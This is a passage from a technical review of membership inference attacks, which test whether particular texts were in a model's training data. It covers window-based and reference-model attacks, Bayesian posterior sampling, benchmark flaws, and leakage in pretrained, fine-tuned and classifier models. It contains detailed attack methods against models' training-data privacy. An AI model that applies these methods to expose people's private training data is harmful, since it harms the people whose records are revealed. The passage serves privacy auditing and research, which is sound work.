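In neighbourhood comparison, the attacker writes many slightly altered copies of a text, runs them all through the target model, and compares the original's likelihood with the copies' average. If the original is much more likely than the copies, the model may have memorised its exact wording. The method assumes that the copies are as natural as the original, which is hard to achieve because swapping words in a well-written sentence usually makes it less likely under any model. It is also slow. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*,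 estimate that it takes about 101 runs per text.

When the target is a fine-tuned version of a public model, the public model is a better basis for comparison, and attackers such as Ran and colleagues compare the two models' scores on the whole text. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, studied how the difference in loss is distributed across individual tokens. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, on 10,000 educational texts and measured how much lower each token's loss was under the fine-tuned model than under the base model.

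The average improvement was 0.393 nats for members and 0.331 for non-members. About 1.8% of members' tokens lay more than three standard deviations from the average, compared with 0.3% in a normal distribution. But the largest improvements were about equally common in both groups. Chen and colleagues attribute these to specialist terms that occur throughout the fine-tuning data, which the model learns from many texts and so predicts better in new ones too. These terms add noise to the average without helping to distinguish members from non-members. The two groups differed most on tokens that the fine-tuned model predicted worse than the base model did, where members' losses rose less.

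Their attack therefore ignores the size of the improvement. It slides a window of $w$ tokens along the text and counts how often the target model has the lower loss:

$$T(w) = \frac{1}{n-w+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-w+1} \mathbb{1}\left[\sum_{j=i}^{i+w-1}\ell_j^{\text{base}} > \sum_{j=i}^{i+w-1}\ell_j^{\text{target}}\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose a member has ten windows that each improve by 0.1, while a non-member has nine that get worse by 0.1 and one, containing a specialist term, that improves by 5. The average improvement is 0.1 for the member and 0.41 for the non-member, so averaging wrongly ranks the non-member higher. The fraction of windows that improve is 1 for the member and 0.1 for the non-member.

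Very short windows are noisy, and very long ones nearly always contain an extreme token, so Chen and colleagues average the score over several window lengths. The windows probably help mainly by averaging out noise. Chen and colleagues describe them as a way to capture memorised phrases, but their data give little support for that, since the extreme tokens were scattered almost exactly as if placed at random.

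Ilić and colleagues also found the signal in tokens that the model gets wrong. They keep only the positions where the target model's top guess is incorrect, add up the increases in the correct token's log-probability relative to the base model, add up the decreases separately, and divide the first total by the second. Multiplying all the changes by the same factor doesn't change the ratio, so a text doesn't score higher just because its predictions are volatile. They object that earlier attacks reduced a whole sequence to a single number. Their attack also produces a single number, but it discards the uninformative tokens first.

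All of these attacks need probabilities or losses, but many commercial services return only text. For that case, Hallinan and colleagues propose an attack called n-gram coverage. They give the model the opening of a document, sample many continuations, and compare each with the real one. An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive tokens, and the coverage of the real continuation is the share of its tokens that lie inside a run of at least $L$ tokens that also occurs in the generated text. If the real continuation has ten tokens and shares one run of four tokens and another of two with the generated text, then coverage with $L=3$ is 0.4. The attacker can take the highest coverage over all samples, on the reasoning that a model is unlikely to reproduce a text it never trained on.

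That reasoning fails for boilerplate such as licence terms, which a model can reproduce from other copies. The attack also misses members that are detectable from the loss but never appear in generated text. Hayes and colleagues examined the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as the most likely members, 713 of which were members. Even for the member that was easiest to extract, they estimated that an attacker would need more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of generating the 50 tokens that followed the prompt. Coverage is easier to achieve because partial matches count, but it still depends on the model repeating some of the text.

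### Posterior samples in place of reference models

The attacker uses reference models to estimate how a record's score would vary among models that never trained on it. The attacker can train many models, or train one, put a posterior over its weights, and draw samples from it. Each sample is a model that the same data could plausibly have produced. The attacker's model is Bayesian, but the target can be an ordinary model.

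*How does Bayesian Sampling help Membership Inference Attacks?* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents the Bayesian membership inference attack (BMIA). The attacker trains a single reference model on data from the same population as the target model's training data, then uses a Laplace approximation to estimate a posterior over the weights of its last layer. For each of $M$ draws from this posterior, the attacker computes the record's score, which is the raw score of the correct class minus the highest raw score among the other classes. The attack flags the record as a member if the target model's score $s_0$ is far enough above the draws' average score $\bar{s}$, relative to their spread.

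Liu and colleagues explain the benefit with a formula for the variance of that difference. With $K$ reference models and $M$ draws from each, a non-member has

$$\text{Var}(s_0 - \bar{s}) = \left(1 + \frac{1}{K}\right)\sigma^2_{\text{inter}} + \left(1 + \frac{1}{KM}\right)\sigma^2_{\text{intra}}$$

The first variance, $\sigma^2_{\text{inter}}$, measures how much the average score changes when a model trains on a different sample of data. The second, $\sigma^2_{\text{intra}}$, measures how much the score varies between draws from one model's posterior. The proof splits the variance of one score into these two parts and adds the variance of the target's score to that of the average. LiRA corresponds to $M=1$. A smaller total variance lets the attacker set a lower threshold at the same false-positive rate and catch more members.

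The formula also shows that extra draws from a single reference model can reduce the total only so far. If both variances are 1, one reference model gives a total of 4 with one draw and 3 with unlimited draws, while eight reference models with one draw each give 2.25. Unlimited draws from one model give a lower total than one draw from each of eight models only if $\sigma^2_{\text{intra}}$ is more than seven times $\sigma^2_{\text{inter}}$.

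Yet BMIA with one reference model beat LiRA with eight in the experiments. The table gives the share of members identified at a 1% false-positive rate. The first three datasets contain images and the rest contain text.

| Dataset | LiRA, 8 reference models | RMIA, 8 reference models | BMIA, 1 reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8.32% | 5.55% | 9.48% |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.20% | 16.91% | 35.75% |
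| ImageNet | 11.90% | 13.54% | 13.59% |
| Emotion | 4.73% | 4.73% | 6.28% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 30.32% | 11.57% | 33.47% |
| AG News | 4.89% | 4.10% | 5.71% |
| DBpedia | 1.24% | 1.55% | 1.89% |
| TREC-6 | 5.13% | 5.44% | 6.89% |

The width of the bell curves is probably part of the explanation. Eight scores give a poor estimate of how much a record's score varies, which is why Carlini and colleagues shared one width across records when they had few models. Hundreds of draws give a stable estimate for each record. The estimates may be too small overall, but ranking records requires only that their relative sizes be right.

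On CIFAR-100, training took 26 minutes of processor time for BMIA and 212 minutes for the eight models. The gain in power is less general than the CIFAR-100 row suggests. Another eight-model attack, which uses the reference scores without fitting bell curves, caught 27.35% of members on CIFAR-100, and BMIA was level with RMIA on ImageNet. Training more models still helps. With 64 models, LiRA caught 43.33% of members on CIFAR-100, compared with 35.75% for BMIA with one model. BMIA with 64 models caught 45.57%, so sampling added only about two points.

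BMIA's results also depended on the choice of approximation. On CIFAR-10, it caught 9.48% of members with the Laplace approximation, 7.94% with Monte Carlo dropout, and 6.61% with SWAG, which fits a bell curve to the weights that a model passes through late in training. With dropout or SWAG, BMIA would have fallen behind LiRA with eight models.

The text results come from classifiers that give each document one label, such as its topic, so the score is a single confidence, as it is for images. Most were fine-tuned versions of BERT, a 2018 language model, but the 20 Newsgroups classifier used weighted word counts. Liu and colleagues attacked only non-Bayesian models and did not test any that predict the next token. Their formula assumes that a non-member's score on the target varies as much as a score from a single posterior draw. A Bayesian target averages many draws, so its score should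 vary less, and an attacker would do better to average the reference draws in the same way before comparing scores.

### A low-rank version for models that generate text

The Laplace approximation requires calculating how sharply the loss curves around the trained weights, which takes a lot of computation when the output covers a whole vocabulary. The last layer of Llama-2 7B alone has about 131 million weights. *Bayesian Low-Rank Posteriors for Scalable Membership Inference* (Nguyen, Cinà and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with an attack called LIBRA, tested on vision-language models, which write answers to questions about images.

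The target in their tests is a public model that someone has fine-tuned with LoRA on private data. The attacker fine-tunes the same public model on similar data, also with LoRA, and fits a SWAG posterior to the LoRA weights only. After the fine-tuning has converged, the attacker keeps training and saves snapshots of these weights. Their average $\bar\theta$ becomes the centre of the posterior. A new reference model is then

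$$\theta^{(k)} = \bar\theta + \sqrt{\kappa}\,\Sigma_{\text{diag}}^{1/2}\, z_1 + \sqrt{\frac{\kappa}{M-1}}\;\hat{D}\, z_2$$

where $\Sigma_{\text{diag}}$ holds the variance of each weight over the snapshots, the columns of $\hat{D}$ are the last $M$ snapshots' deviations from the running average, $z_1$ and $z_2$ are random draws from standard bell curves, and $\kappa$ sets how widely the samples spread. The second term moves each weight independently, and the third moves weights together in directions that training actually took. Each sample changes only about 10 million LoRA weights, on top of a frozen model with about a billion, so the attacker can make 15 reference models from one training run. The score is the probability of the whole answer, converted with $\phi$ as in LiRA. Answers about a document are usually short, so that probability need not be vanishingly small and the conversion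 is useful again.

The main tests measured how well attacks could tell whether a particular business invoice was in the fine-tuning data. Against DeepSeek-VL2, one of three target models, LIBRA identified 14.0% of members at a 3% false-positive rate, while the best competing attack identified 5.3%. In a harder test, the attacker had the image but not the questions and answers used in training. LIBRA identified 33.0% of members against a second model, Idefics2, while the best competing attack identified 11.3%.

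LIBRA did not keep its lead on the third model, Qwen2-VL, where it caught 38.33% of members and LiRA with four trained reference models caught 40.67%. That difference could be chance, because the published rates are multiples of a third of a percentage point, which suggests 300 members in each test and a standard error of nearly three points. Monte Carlo dropout also did better than SWAG on Qwen2-VL with real invoices, at 42.00%, but worse on the other two models.

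To test whether the samples can stand in for trained models, Nguyen and colleagues compared their scores with those of four separately trained reference models. The average score for each invoice agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.926, but the spread was too small because the sampled models were too similar to one another. When the researchers set each invoice's threshold to give a 3% false-positive rate, the actual rate was 12.67% with $\kappa = 2$ and 9% with $\kappa = 8$. This is expected from the variance formula, because a posterior around one solution leaves out most of the variation between models trained on different data. The error has little effect on ranking invoices, and the catch rates above come from ranking, with one threshold chosen across all the invoices. However, an auditor who relied on the stated false-positive rate would wrongly flag at least three times as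 many records as expected.

The attack also weakens when the attacker guesses the wrong fine-tuning method. Against a target tuned with LoRA-XS, a variant with about 10,000 trainable weights, LIBRA's LoRA samples identified 5.67% of members at a 3% false-positive rate, and competing attacks did no better. SWAG places no restriction on the form of the output, so the method should run on a text-only language model without changes, but Nguyen and colleagues tested it only on models that also take images as input.

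## How much membership can be detected in text models

A Bayesian text model can leak noticeably more or less membership information than an ordinary one only if the ordinary one leaks some. Image classifiers usually do, because they train on a few tens of thousands of pictures many times over. A large language model trains on billions or trillions of tokens, most of them once, so the membership of any one document should be harder to detect.

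### Why early benchmarks gave high scores

Hayes and colleagues recount that several papers reported AUCs of about 0.8 against pretrained language models. Much of that success probably came from the choice of test texts. Scoring an attack requires texts known to be in the training data and texts known not to be. Researchers who didn't train the model can't hold out a random sample, so early benchmarks sorted texts by date. WikiMIA, for example, takes Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from 2023 onwards as non-members. The labels are right, but the two groups also differ in subject and vocabulary. An attack that gave a low membership score to every article mentioning ChatGPT would do well on WikiMIA without using any information about the model.

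*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) attacked the benchmarks without querying any model. These blind attacks beat the published ones, even on test sets whose designers had tried to remove differences between members and non-members. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that on WikiMIA, a classifier that only counted words caught 94.7% of members at a 5% false-positive rate. A high score on such a benchmark therefore doesn't show whether the model leaks membership information.

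Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) measured how much differences in date between members and non-members contribute to an attack's success in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* They ran five attacks on Pythia models with up to 12 billion weights. The members came from the training set of the Pile, a large public collection of text, and the non-members from its test set. Against the largest model, the loss attack had an AUC of 0.513 over the whole Pile. The best attack, which used another public language model for comparison, had 0.558. Attacks exceeded 0.6 only on code from GitHub. They then replaced the Wikipedia non-members with articles written from August 2023 onwards, and the comparison attack's AUC on Wikipedia rose from 0.579 to 0.796 on the same model.

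Duan and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak signal. One is that the training set is huge and the model is trained on it only about once. The other is that documents share text. In the Wikipedia and arXiv (scientific preprint) test sets, on average more than 30% of the seven-word sequences in a non-member also occur in the training data, so part of a typical non-member's text was in the training data. When they kept only the non-members with at most 20% overlap, the loss attack's AUC on medical papers rose from 0.506 to 0.780. They warn against treating this as a better test, because it selects non-members that are unlike the members.

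The same warning applies to a more recent benchmark, *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), which uses OLMo 2, a family of language models whose training data is public. Shi and colleagues matched members and non-members on vocabulary everywhere, and on text quality and date where they could. A word-count classifier then scored 0.50, so the blind attack no longer works. Across 18 attacks and models with 1 to 32 billion weights, the best average AUC was 0.68. Two attacks reached it, one of which simply divides loss by compressed length. But Shi and colleagues also discarded every non-member that shared 20% or more of its 13-token runs with the training data. This removes non-members full of stock phrases but keeps such members, so the members may be easier to predict for reasons unrelated to training, and part of the 0.68 could come from that. The score also depended heavily on the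 kind of text, with curated maths problems far easier to detect than anything else.

*CheckMIABench* avoids the selection problem. Developers shuffle the data before training, so texts used before and after a given checkpoint come from the same distribution. Wang, Wang and colleagues took a checkpoint of each Pythia model near the end of its first pass through the data and used earlier texts as members and later ones as non-members. They tested six attacks on five models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. The AUCs were between 0.487 and 0.513, and none was significantly above chance. The standard error was about 0.013, so the tests could not reliably detect a true AUC of 0.52. None of the attacks trained reference models, so the results don't show whether the signal is missing or the attacks are too weak to find it.

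### Strong attacks on pretrained models

Hayes and colleagues tested that question by running LiRA with 128 reference models per attack. They trained the models on C4, a public collection of web text, and gave each reference model a random half of a fixed pool, so members and non-members differed only by chance. In the main test, each model was trained in a single pass on 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using limited compute well.

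| Weights (millions) | 10 | 85 | 140 | 302 | 489 | 604 | 1,018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.592 | 0.699 | 0.683 | 0.689 | 0.547 | 0.654 | 0.553 |

The attack beats chance at every size, so pretraining leaves a detectable trace. But no model reaches an AUC of 0.7, and the AUC doesn't rise or fall steadily with size. Hayes and colleagues had expected detection to stay roughly level because they gave larger models proportionally more data. Training settings may explain some of the variation. In another experiment, the 140-million-weight model had an AUC of only 0.573 after one pass, and Hayes and colleagues attributed the difference from the table to the learning rate. That difference is about two thirds of the table's range, so the table is weak evidence about the effect of size itself. When the researchers gave every model the same 8.3 million texts, detection did increase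 steadily with size.

Repetition had a clearer effect. The attack's AUC was 0.620 against a model with 44 million weights trained for one pass over its whole dataset. When the same model was trained for two passes over half of the data, which kept the total number of tokens the same, the AUC was 0.628 after the first pass and 0.744 after the second. Over ten passes, the AUC for the 140-million-weight model rose from 0.573 to 0.797. The second pass made members easier to rank above non-members on average, but it didn't make the most exposed members easier to identify at low false-positive rates, where LiRA did slightly worse than after the first pass.

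Results for individual texts were also unstable. The probability that LiRA correctly identifies a given training text as a member had an average standard deviation of 0.143, and for many texts it was near 0.5, so a different random seed could easily change the classification. It would be hard to tell a real difference from this noise by comparing one Bayesian training run with one ordinary run on pretraining data.

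### One document in a real training run

The models that Hayes and colleagues attacked were small by current standards, and none was trained with a developer's actual recipe. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) came closer to real conditions with OLMo 2 1B, the smallest model in its family. The Allen Institute for AI trained it on 4 trillion tokens and then on another 50 billion in a "mid-training" stage. The institute published the data and the random seeds, so Banaei and colleagues could repeat the mid-training stage with the same data in the same order, replacing only 0.135% of the tokens with documents of their own.

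They chose the documents in 7,814 pairs. The two documents in a pair came from the same kind of source, had similar lengths, and were about equally hard for the model to predict beforehand. A coin flip decided which one to insert and which to hold out. The institute's own run from the same seed shows how the model would have turned out without the insertions. Write $s$ for a document's average log-probability per token. Its gain $g$ is how much higher $s$ is in the model with the insertions than in the institute's own, and the effect of training is the inserted document's gain minus its partner's, averaged over all pairs:

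$$g = s_{\text{with}} - s_{\text{without}}, \qquad \text{effect} = \text{mean}\left(g_{\text{inserted}} - g_{\text{held out}}\right)$$

The second subtraction is essential. Held-out arXiv papers gained 0.0421 nats per token although the model was not trained on them, probably because it was trained on many other arXiv papers. Training on a particular paper added only another 0.0232, so an attacker who used the raw gain would mostly detect that the model had been trained on similar papers.

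Banaei and colleagues' main results come from 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model, with one document in each pair inserted once into the training data. Training on a document once had an average effect of 0.0221 nats per token, and the inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs. With the same-seed model as the reference, the attack had an AUC of 0.767 but identified only 3.8% of members at a 1% false-positive rate and 0.19% at 0.1%.

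If the scores of members and non-members formed two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.767 would correspond to detecting about 10% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. The real figure is lower partly because one threshold has to serve every kind of document, and arXiv non-members, which had the highest scores, determined that threshold. When Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for each source, the share of members detected rose to 16.5% overall. It was 52.0% for Stack Exchange posts, which are short questions and answers, and 5.5% for arXiv papers. Dividing each document's score by an estimate of its token-level noise raised the overall figure to 31.4%. The attacker needs non-members from the right source to set these thresholds, and some of the thresholds are based on only a few documents.

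No real attacker has the same-seed model. A model that the institute trained on the same data in a different order was almost as good a reference, with an AUC of 0.745. The public checkpoint from just before mid-training gave only 0.603. Without a reference model, the loss attack had an AUC of 0.519 and the best attack 0.566, which agrees with the near-chance results in *CheckMIABench*. A good reference model matters far more than the choice of score, but good references for a commercial model are very hard to get.

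Even with the best reference, an attack can't reliably show that a particular document is a member when members are rare. If 0.2% of the candidates are members, roughly the share of training positions that Banaei and colleagues replaced, more than 99% of the documents flagged at a 1% false-positive rate are non-members.

### Copies, collections and later training

Some of the inserted arXiv papers appeared more than once. The average effect grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies, up to 32.

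| Copies | Effect (nats per token) | Members caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0232 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.0396 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.0802 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.1593 | 79% |

Each of the repeated rows is based on about 100 pairs, so one or two non-members set the threshold and the percentages are rough. Detection still clearly increases with repetition, which fits the result that training on half the data twice raises the AUC. A single paper is likely to be detected once it has somewhere between four and eight copies.

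It is much easier to detect that a model trained on a collection. The effect within a pair averages 0.0221 with a standard deviation of 0.0309, a ratio of about 0.71. Averaging over $n$ pairs shrinks the noise by $\sqrt{n}$, so a one-sided test at the 5% level detects the effect 80% of the time when

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{0.71}\right)^2 \approx 12.3$$

which rounds up to 13 pairs. When Banaei and colleagues repeatedly drew 13 pairs from their data, the test succeeded in 81% of the draws. With the public checkpoint as reference, it needs 87. A newspaper that suspects a developer of training on its archive is therefore in a much better position than one that asks about a single article, provided it can find comparable articles that the developer didn't use. That condition is strict. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 arXiv papers that the model had never read with Stack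 Exchange non-members, the test wrongly called the papers members more than 99.9% of the time. Collecting more papers doesn't cure this error, because it comes from the difference between the sources.

A document's effect on the model fades as training continues. Documents that Banaei and colleagues inserted in the first 4,000 of about 24,000 updates kept 21% of their peak effect at the end of the stage, while documents inserted after update 20,000 kept 82%. But the early documents had a higher peak, 0.0843 nats per token against 0.0217, because the learning rate falls to zero over the stage. Both groups therefore end at about 0.018. Hayes and colleagues found that texts from late in training were more exposed, so the effect of timing probably depends on the learning-rate schedule.

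Membership also remained detectable after the models were trained to be assistants. Banaei and colleagues put both models through the institute's full post-training recipe of fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning. The average effect was 89% as large as before, and the AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.697. The share of members caught at a 1% false-positive rate was 4.7%, slightly higher than before. Stack Exchange posts had been unusually easy to detect, but most of that difference disappeared as their AUC fell from 0.962 to 0.745.

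These results all come from one model with a billion weights. The inserted documents always began at the start of a training window, which may make them easier to detect than ordinary text.

### Fine-tuned language models

Fine-tuning reverses both conditions that protect pretraining data, because the dataset is small and the model usually trains on it several times. Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned their models for three passes over 10,000 sequences of 128 tokens, or 1.28 million tokens. GPT-2, the smallest model in the table below, has about a hundred weights per token in that dataset, whereas Hayes and colleagues trained their models on 20 tokens per weight.

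The table gives results on news articles for the attack that compares the fine-tuned model with its public base model at the tokens the fine-tuned model gets wrong. "Caught" is the share of members the attack identifies at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Model | Full fine-tuning: AUC | Full fine-tuning: caught | LoRA: AUC | LoRA: caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million weights) | 0.993 | 82.6% | 0.553 | 1.5% |
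| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | 0.998 | 98.6% | 0.835 | 7.7% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 0.999 | 99.0% | 0.840 | 17.6% |

The attack on a fully fine-tuned Llama-2 still caught 98.1% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. LoRA makes members much harder to detect, presumably because it trains far fewer weights that could store individual texts. Ilić and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning method matters more than model size. That is true of their fully fine-tuned models but not of the LoRA ones, where the share of members caught rises more than tenfold from the smallest model to the largest. The LoRA and fully fine-tuned versions also probably didn't learn the articles equally well, so the comparison may exaggerate how much privacy LoRA adds at a given level of performance.

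More fine-tuning data weakens the signal here too. When Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion weights using LoRA, the AUC was 0.870 with 10,000 training texts, 0.797 with 50,000 and 0.724 with 250,000. Extra passes over the data strengthen the signal, but even one can reveal many members. In a smaller test on a fully fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, the attack identified 54.1% of members after one pass and 90.2% after three. *Win-k* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a Pythia model with 160 million weights. The AUC was close to 0.5 before fine-tuning, rose substantially with each of the first two passes, and rose only a little with the third.

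These numbers depend on the attack as well as the model. On the LoRA version of Llama-2, a plain loss threshold had an AUC of 0.579, against 0.840 for the stronger attack. Chen and colleagues designed an attack that compares losses over short windows. Averaged over eleven fine-tuning datasets, it had an AUC of 0.839 and caught 14.6% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, while the best earlier attacks reached 0.754 and 5.2%. An audit that uses an older attack can easily make a fine-tuned model look safer than it is.

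### Text classifiers

The evidence on classifiers that give each text a single label is older and less consistent. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against NLP Classification Models*, Shejwalkar, Inan and colleagues (2021) attacked both transformers and older recurrent networks. They found it much easier to tell whether a particular user's texts were in the training data than whether a single text was, presumably because several weak signals from one person add up, as they do for collections. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing and Defending against Membership Inference Attacks in Natural Language Processing Classification*, reported that text classifiers were in some cases at greater risk than image classifiers.

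Novak and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks on NLP Text Classifiers*, found much less detectable membership. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a compact transformer, to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. A loss-threshold attack had an AUC of 0.580 after three passes over the training data and 0.565 after two, with almost no change in the classifier's accuracy. An attack on a simpler classifier based on weighted word counts had an AUC of 0.562.

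Even these modest figures are probably too high, for the same reason as those from the early language-model benchmarks. Novak and Abusaqer took their members from the official training set and their non-members from the official validation set, which was harder. DistilBERT's average loss was 0.051 on its training sentences, 0.234 on sentences held back from the official training set, and 0.447 on the validation sentences. More than half of the gap between members and non-members therefore comes from the difference between the two sets. For the word-count classifier, the share is nearly three quarters. Using the held-back sentences as non-members would have removed this difference.

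A loss threshold is also a weak attack. The posterior-sampling attack of Liu and colleagues identified about a third of members on a 20-topic newsgroup classifier, nearly as many as on CIFAR-100, so text classifiers can leak about as much as image classifiers when the task has many classes. When there are two classes and most examples are easy to classify, a good classifier gives nearly the same output for members and non-members.

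### Which text settings resemble the image experiments

Text classifiers are the closest in form to Galinkin's image classifiers, because they also produce one vector of class probabilities per record. Those with many classes and a small training set also have a membership signal of similar strength. A language model fine-tuned with LoRA differs more in form, but it leaks a similar amount, which leaves room for Bayesian averaging to increase or reduce the leakage, and it is practical to put a distribution over the LoRA weights. Full fine-tuning on a small dataset leaks so much that a Bayesian version could hardly leak more, although it might leak less.

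By a rough calculation, Bayesian averaging would make little difference to membership inference on models pretrained on a large collection. Suppose scores follow bell curves and Bayesian averaging increases the distance between the members' and non-members' curves by 40%, about the increase in the attacker's advantage that Galinkin measured on images. For the LoRA version of Llama-2 (AUC 0.840), the share of members caught at a 1% false-positive rate would rise from about 18% to 36%. For the largest model that Hayes and colleagues trained (AUC 0.553), it would rise from 1.6% to 2.0%, a difference that a test on a few thousand texts would probably miss. Documents that appear many times in the pretraining data are an exception, because their signal is as strong as in fine-tuning.

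## What a model's outputs reveal about membership

A Bayesian text model can leak more about membership than an ordinary one for two separate reasons. Its training may leave different traces of each record in the weights, or the service that runs it may publish extra numbers, such as an uncertainty score. Galinkin's explanation is that a Bayesian model reveals members because it loses confidence on unfamiliar inputs, but this does not separate the two reasons. The difference matters because a provider can quickly stop publishing a number but must retrain the model to change its weights.

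### Outputs computed from other outputs

Suppose a service computes output $B$ from output $A$ without using the training data again. An attacker who sees $A$ can compute $B$ and run any attack that works on $B$, so the best attack on $A$ is at least as good as the best attack on $B$ at every false-positive rate. This is the data-processing inequality applied to membership. $B$ reveals strictly less about membership than $A$ when, among records with the same $B$, the value of $A$ still helps separate members from non-members.

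The table applies this to a Bayesian classifier, roughly from the least revealing output to the most.

| Output | Computed from | What the computation discards |
|---|---|---|
| Top label | Averaged probabilities | How confident the model is |
| Prediction set (all labels above a fixed cut-off) | Averaged probabilities | The exact probabilities and their order |
| Averaged probabilities | Weight samples' predictions | How far the samples disagree |
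| Averaged probabilities and model uncertainty | Weight samples' predictions | Which samples disagree, and how |
| Each weight sample's prediction | Sampled weights | Everything else in the weights |

Neither the top label nor the prediction set always reveals more than the other, because the set {sport, business} doesn't show which label is more probable, and the label "sport" doesn't show whether "business" came close. The table omits total entropy because anyone can compute it from the averaged probabilities, but publishing model uncertainty does add information. Smith and Gal show that the variance across samples is, up to a constant, the leading term in a series for model uncertainty, so a service that publishes the variance instead probably reveals about as much.

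An attacker who sees only averaged probabilities can't distinguish two texts with the same average, even if the model's weight samples agree on one and disagree on the other. In an invented example, a classifier with two labels averages the predictions of four weight samples. On a merger story, all four give the correct label a probability of 0.80. On a match report, they give it 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.23. Both averages are 0.80 and both total entropies are 0.50 nats, but model uncertainty is zero for the merger story and 0.32 nats for the match report. If training on a text makes the samples agree on it, as Rezaei and colleagues found for ensembles on images, the merger story is more likely to be a member.

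Publishing the model uncertainty alongside the average prediction reveals much less when each sampled network is nearly certain. Suppose ten networks each give the correct label a probability of either 0.95 or 0.05. An average of 0.68 is then possible only if seven networks were right, so the average already determines the model uncertainty. The uncertainty adds information only where individual networks are less certain, as they might be on short or ambiguous texts.

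The ordering also assumes that the attacker gets the same number of answers from the same samples. Suppose a service draws a fresh weight sample for each query and returns only a label. An attacker who repeats the query will always get the same label for the merger story, but a different one about a quarter of the time for the match report. The labels then reveal disagreement between samples that averaged probabilities would have hidden. Averaging over a fixed set of samples before choosing the label prevents this.

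Language models that return only text have a similar weakness, because an attacker can estimate their probabilities by sampling repeatedly. With 900 samples, the standard error on a probability of 0.3 is about 0.015. The attack of Hallinan and colleagues compares generated continuations with the real one and doesn't need probabilities.

None of this settles whether a Bayesian model leaks more than an ordinary one, because neither model's output can be computed from the other's.

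### Changing only the published number

Rezaei and colleagues kept the same ten trained networks and changed only what the ensemble published, so the differences in their results must come from the choice of output. Averaging had raised the divergence between members' and non-members' confidences from 0.23 to 0.30 for one class of CIFAR-10 images. Publishing the confidence of the first network that agreed with the ensemble's label reduced the divergence only to 0.29, while publishing the highest confidence among the agreeing networks reduced it to 0.26. Among correctly classified images, which are the majority, publishing the highest confidence reduced the divergence from 0.17 to 0.08, below the single network's 0.15.

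However, the highest confidence is a poor measure of uncertainty. For the invented non-member that only seven of ten networks get right, the ensemble would report 0.95 instead of 0.68, hiding the disagreement that makes an ensemble useful. Rezaei and colleagues say it is not known whether the highest confidence is as useful an estimate as a single model's confidence.

### Classifiers that also model the text

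The most direct evidence on text comes from classifiers that are not Bayesian in the sense used here. Makroo, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Modeling p(x)*, compared discriminative classifiers, which model only the probability of a label given the text, with generative ones, which model text and label together. A typical generative classifier puts each candidate label in front of the text, computes how probable the text is after that label, and applies Bayes' rule:

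$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid y)\,P(y)}{P(x)}$$

Like the naive Bayes spam filter, it does all this with fixed parameters.

Makroo and colleagues split the possible leak into a part from modelling the text and a part from modelling the label. Let $P$ be the distribution over texts and labels that the target model has learned, and $Q$ the one that a reference model has learned. The total variation distance, $\text{TV}$, is the largest possible true-positive rate minus false-positive rate for someone who must tell which of two distributions produced an observation. Write $T_X$ for the distance between the two models' text distributions and $T_{Y\mid X}$ for the average distance between their label distributions given a text. Then

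$$\left|T_X - T_{Y\mid X}\right| \;\le\; \text{TV}(P_{XY}, Q_{XY}) \;\le\; T_X + T_{Y\mid X}$$

If the text part is 0.2 and the label part is 0.1, the total lies between 0.1 and 0.3. The inequality correctly bounds the distance between two models, but Makroo and colleagues treat that distance as the attacker's advantage. Real members are training records, not samples from the target model. The inequality therefore identifies the text and the label as possible sources of a leak, but it doesn't measure how much either one leaks.

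Their second result doesn't depend on that assumption. A generative classifier can publish either a joint score, $\log P(x,y)$, for each label or the label probabilities computed from those scores with softmax. Softmax removes $\log P(x)$, which is the same for every label. For example, if the joint scores for two labels are −60 and −62 on one text and −75 and −77 on another, both texts get label probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, but their joint scores differ by 15 nats. By the data processing inequality, joint scores leak at least as much as the label probabilities. They leak strictly more if the text's own probability still helps to identify members once the attacker knows the label probabilities. Makroo and colleagues' condition for equality is slightly wrong. It requires only that the text's probability has the same distribution for members and non-members, but that probability could still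 be informative in combination with the label probabilities.

They also state a theorem for a service that publishes only one score per text, where neither kind of score can be computed from the other. The proof is invalid because it uses Pinsker's inequality as a lower bound on total variation, when the inequality gives an upper bound.

### Results on nine text datasets

Makroo and colleagues trained classifiers from scratch on nine public datasets, with two to six classes and between 6,920 and 120,000 training texts. The discriminative classifier was a BERT-style encoder. One generative classifier processed the label first, as described above, and another was a diffusion model, which learns to rebuild a text and its label from masked tokens. The fourth, a masked language model trained to fill in missing words, falls between discriminative and generative. The table gives AUCs averaged over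 the datasets. The trained attack is a small classifier that takes the target's outputs and the true label as input.

| Classifier | Loss attack | Trained attack on probabilities | Trained attack on raw scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Masked language model | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Generative, label first | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Generative, diffusion | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.98 |

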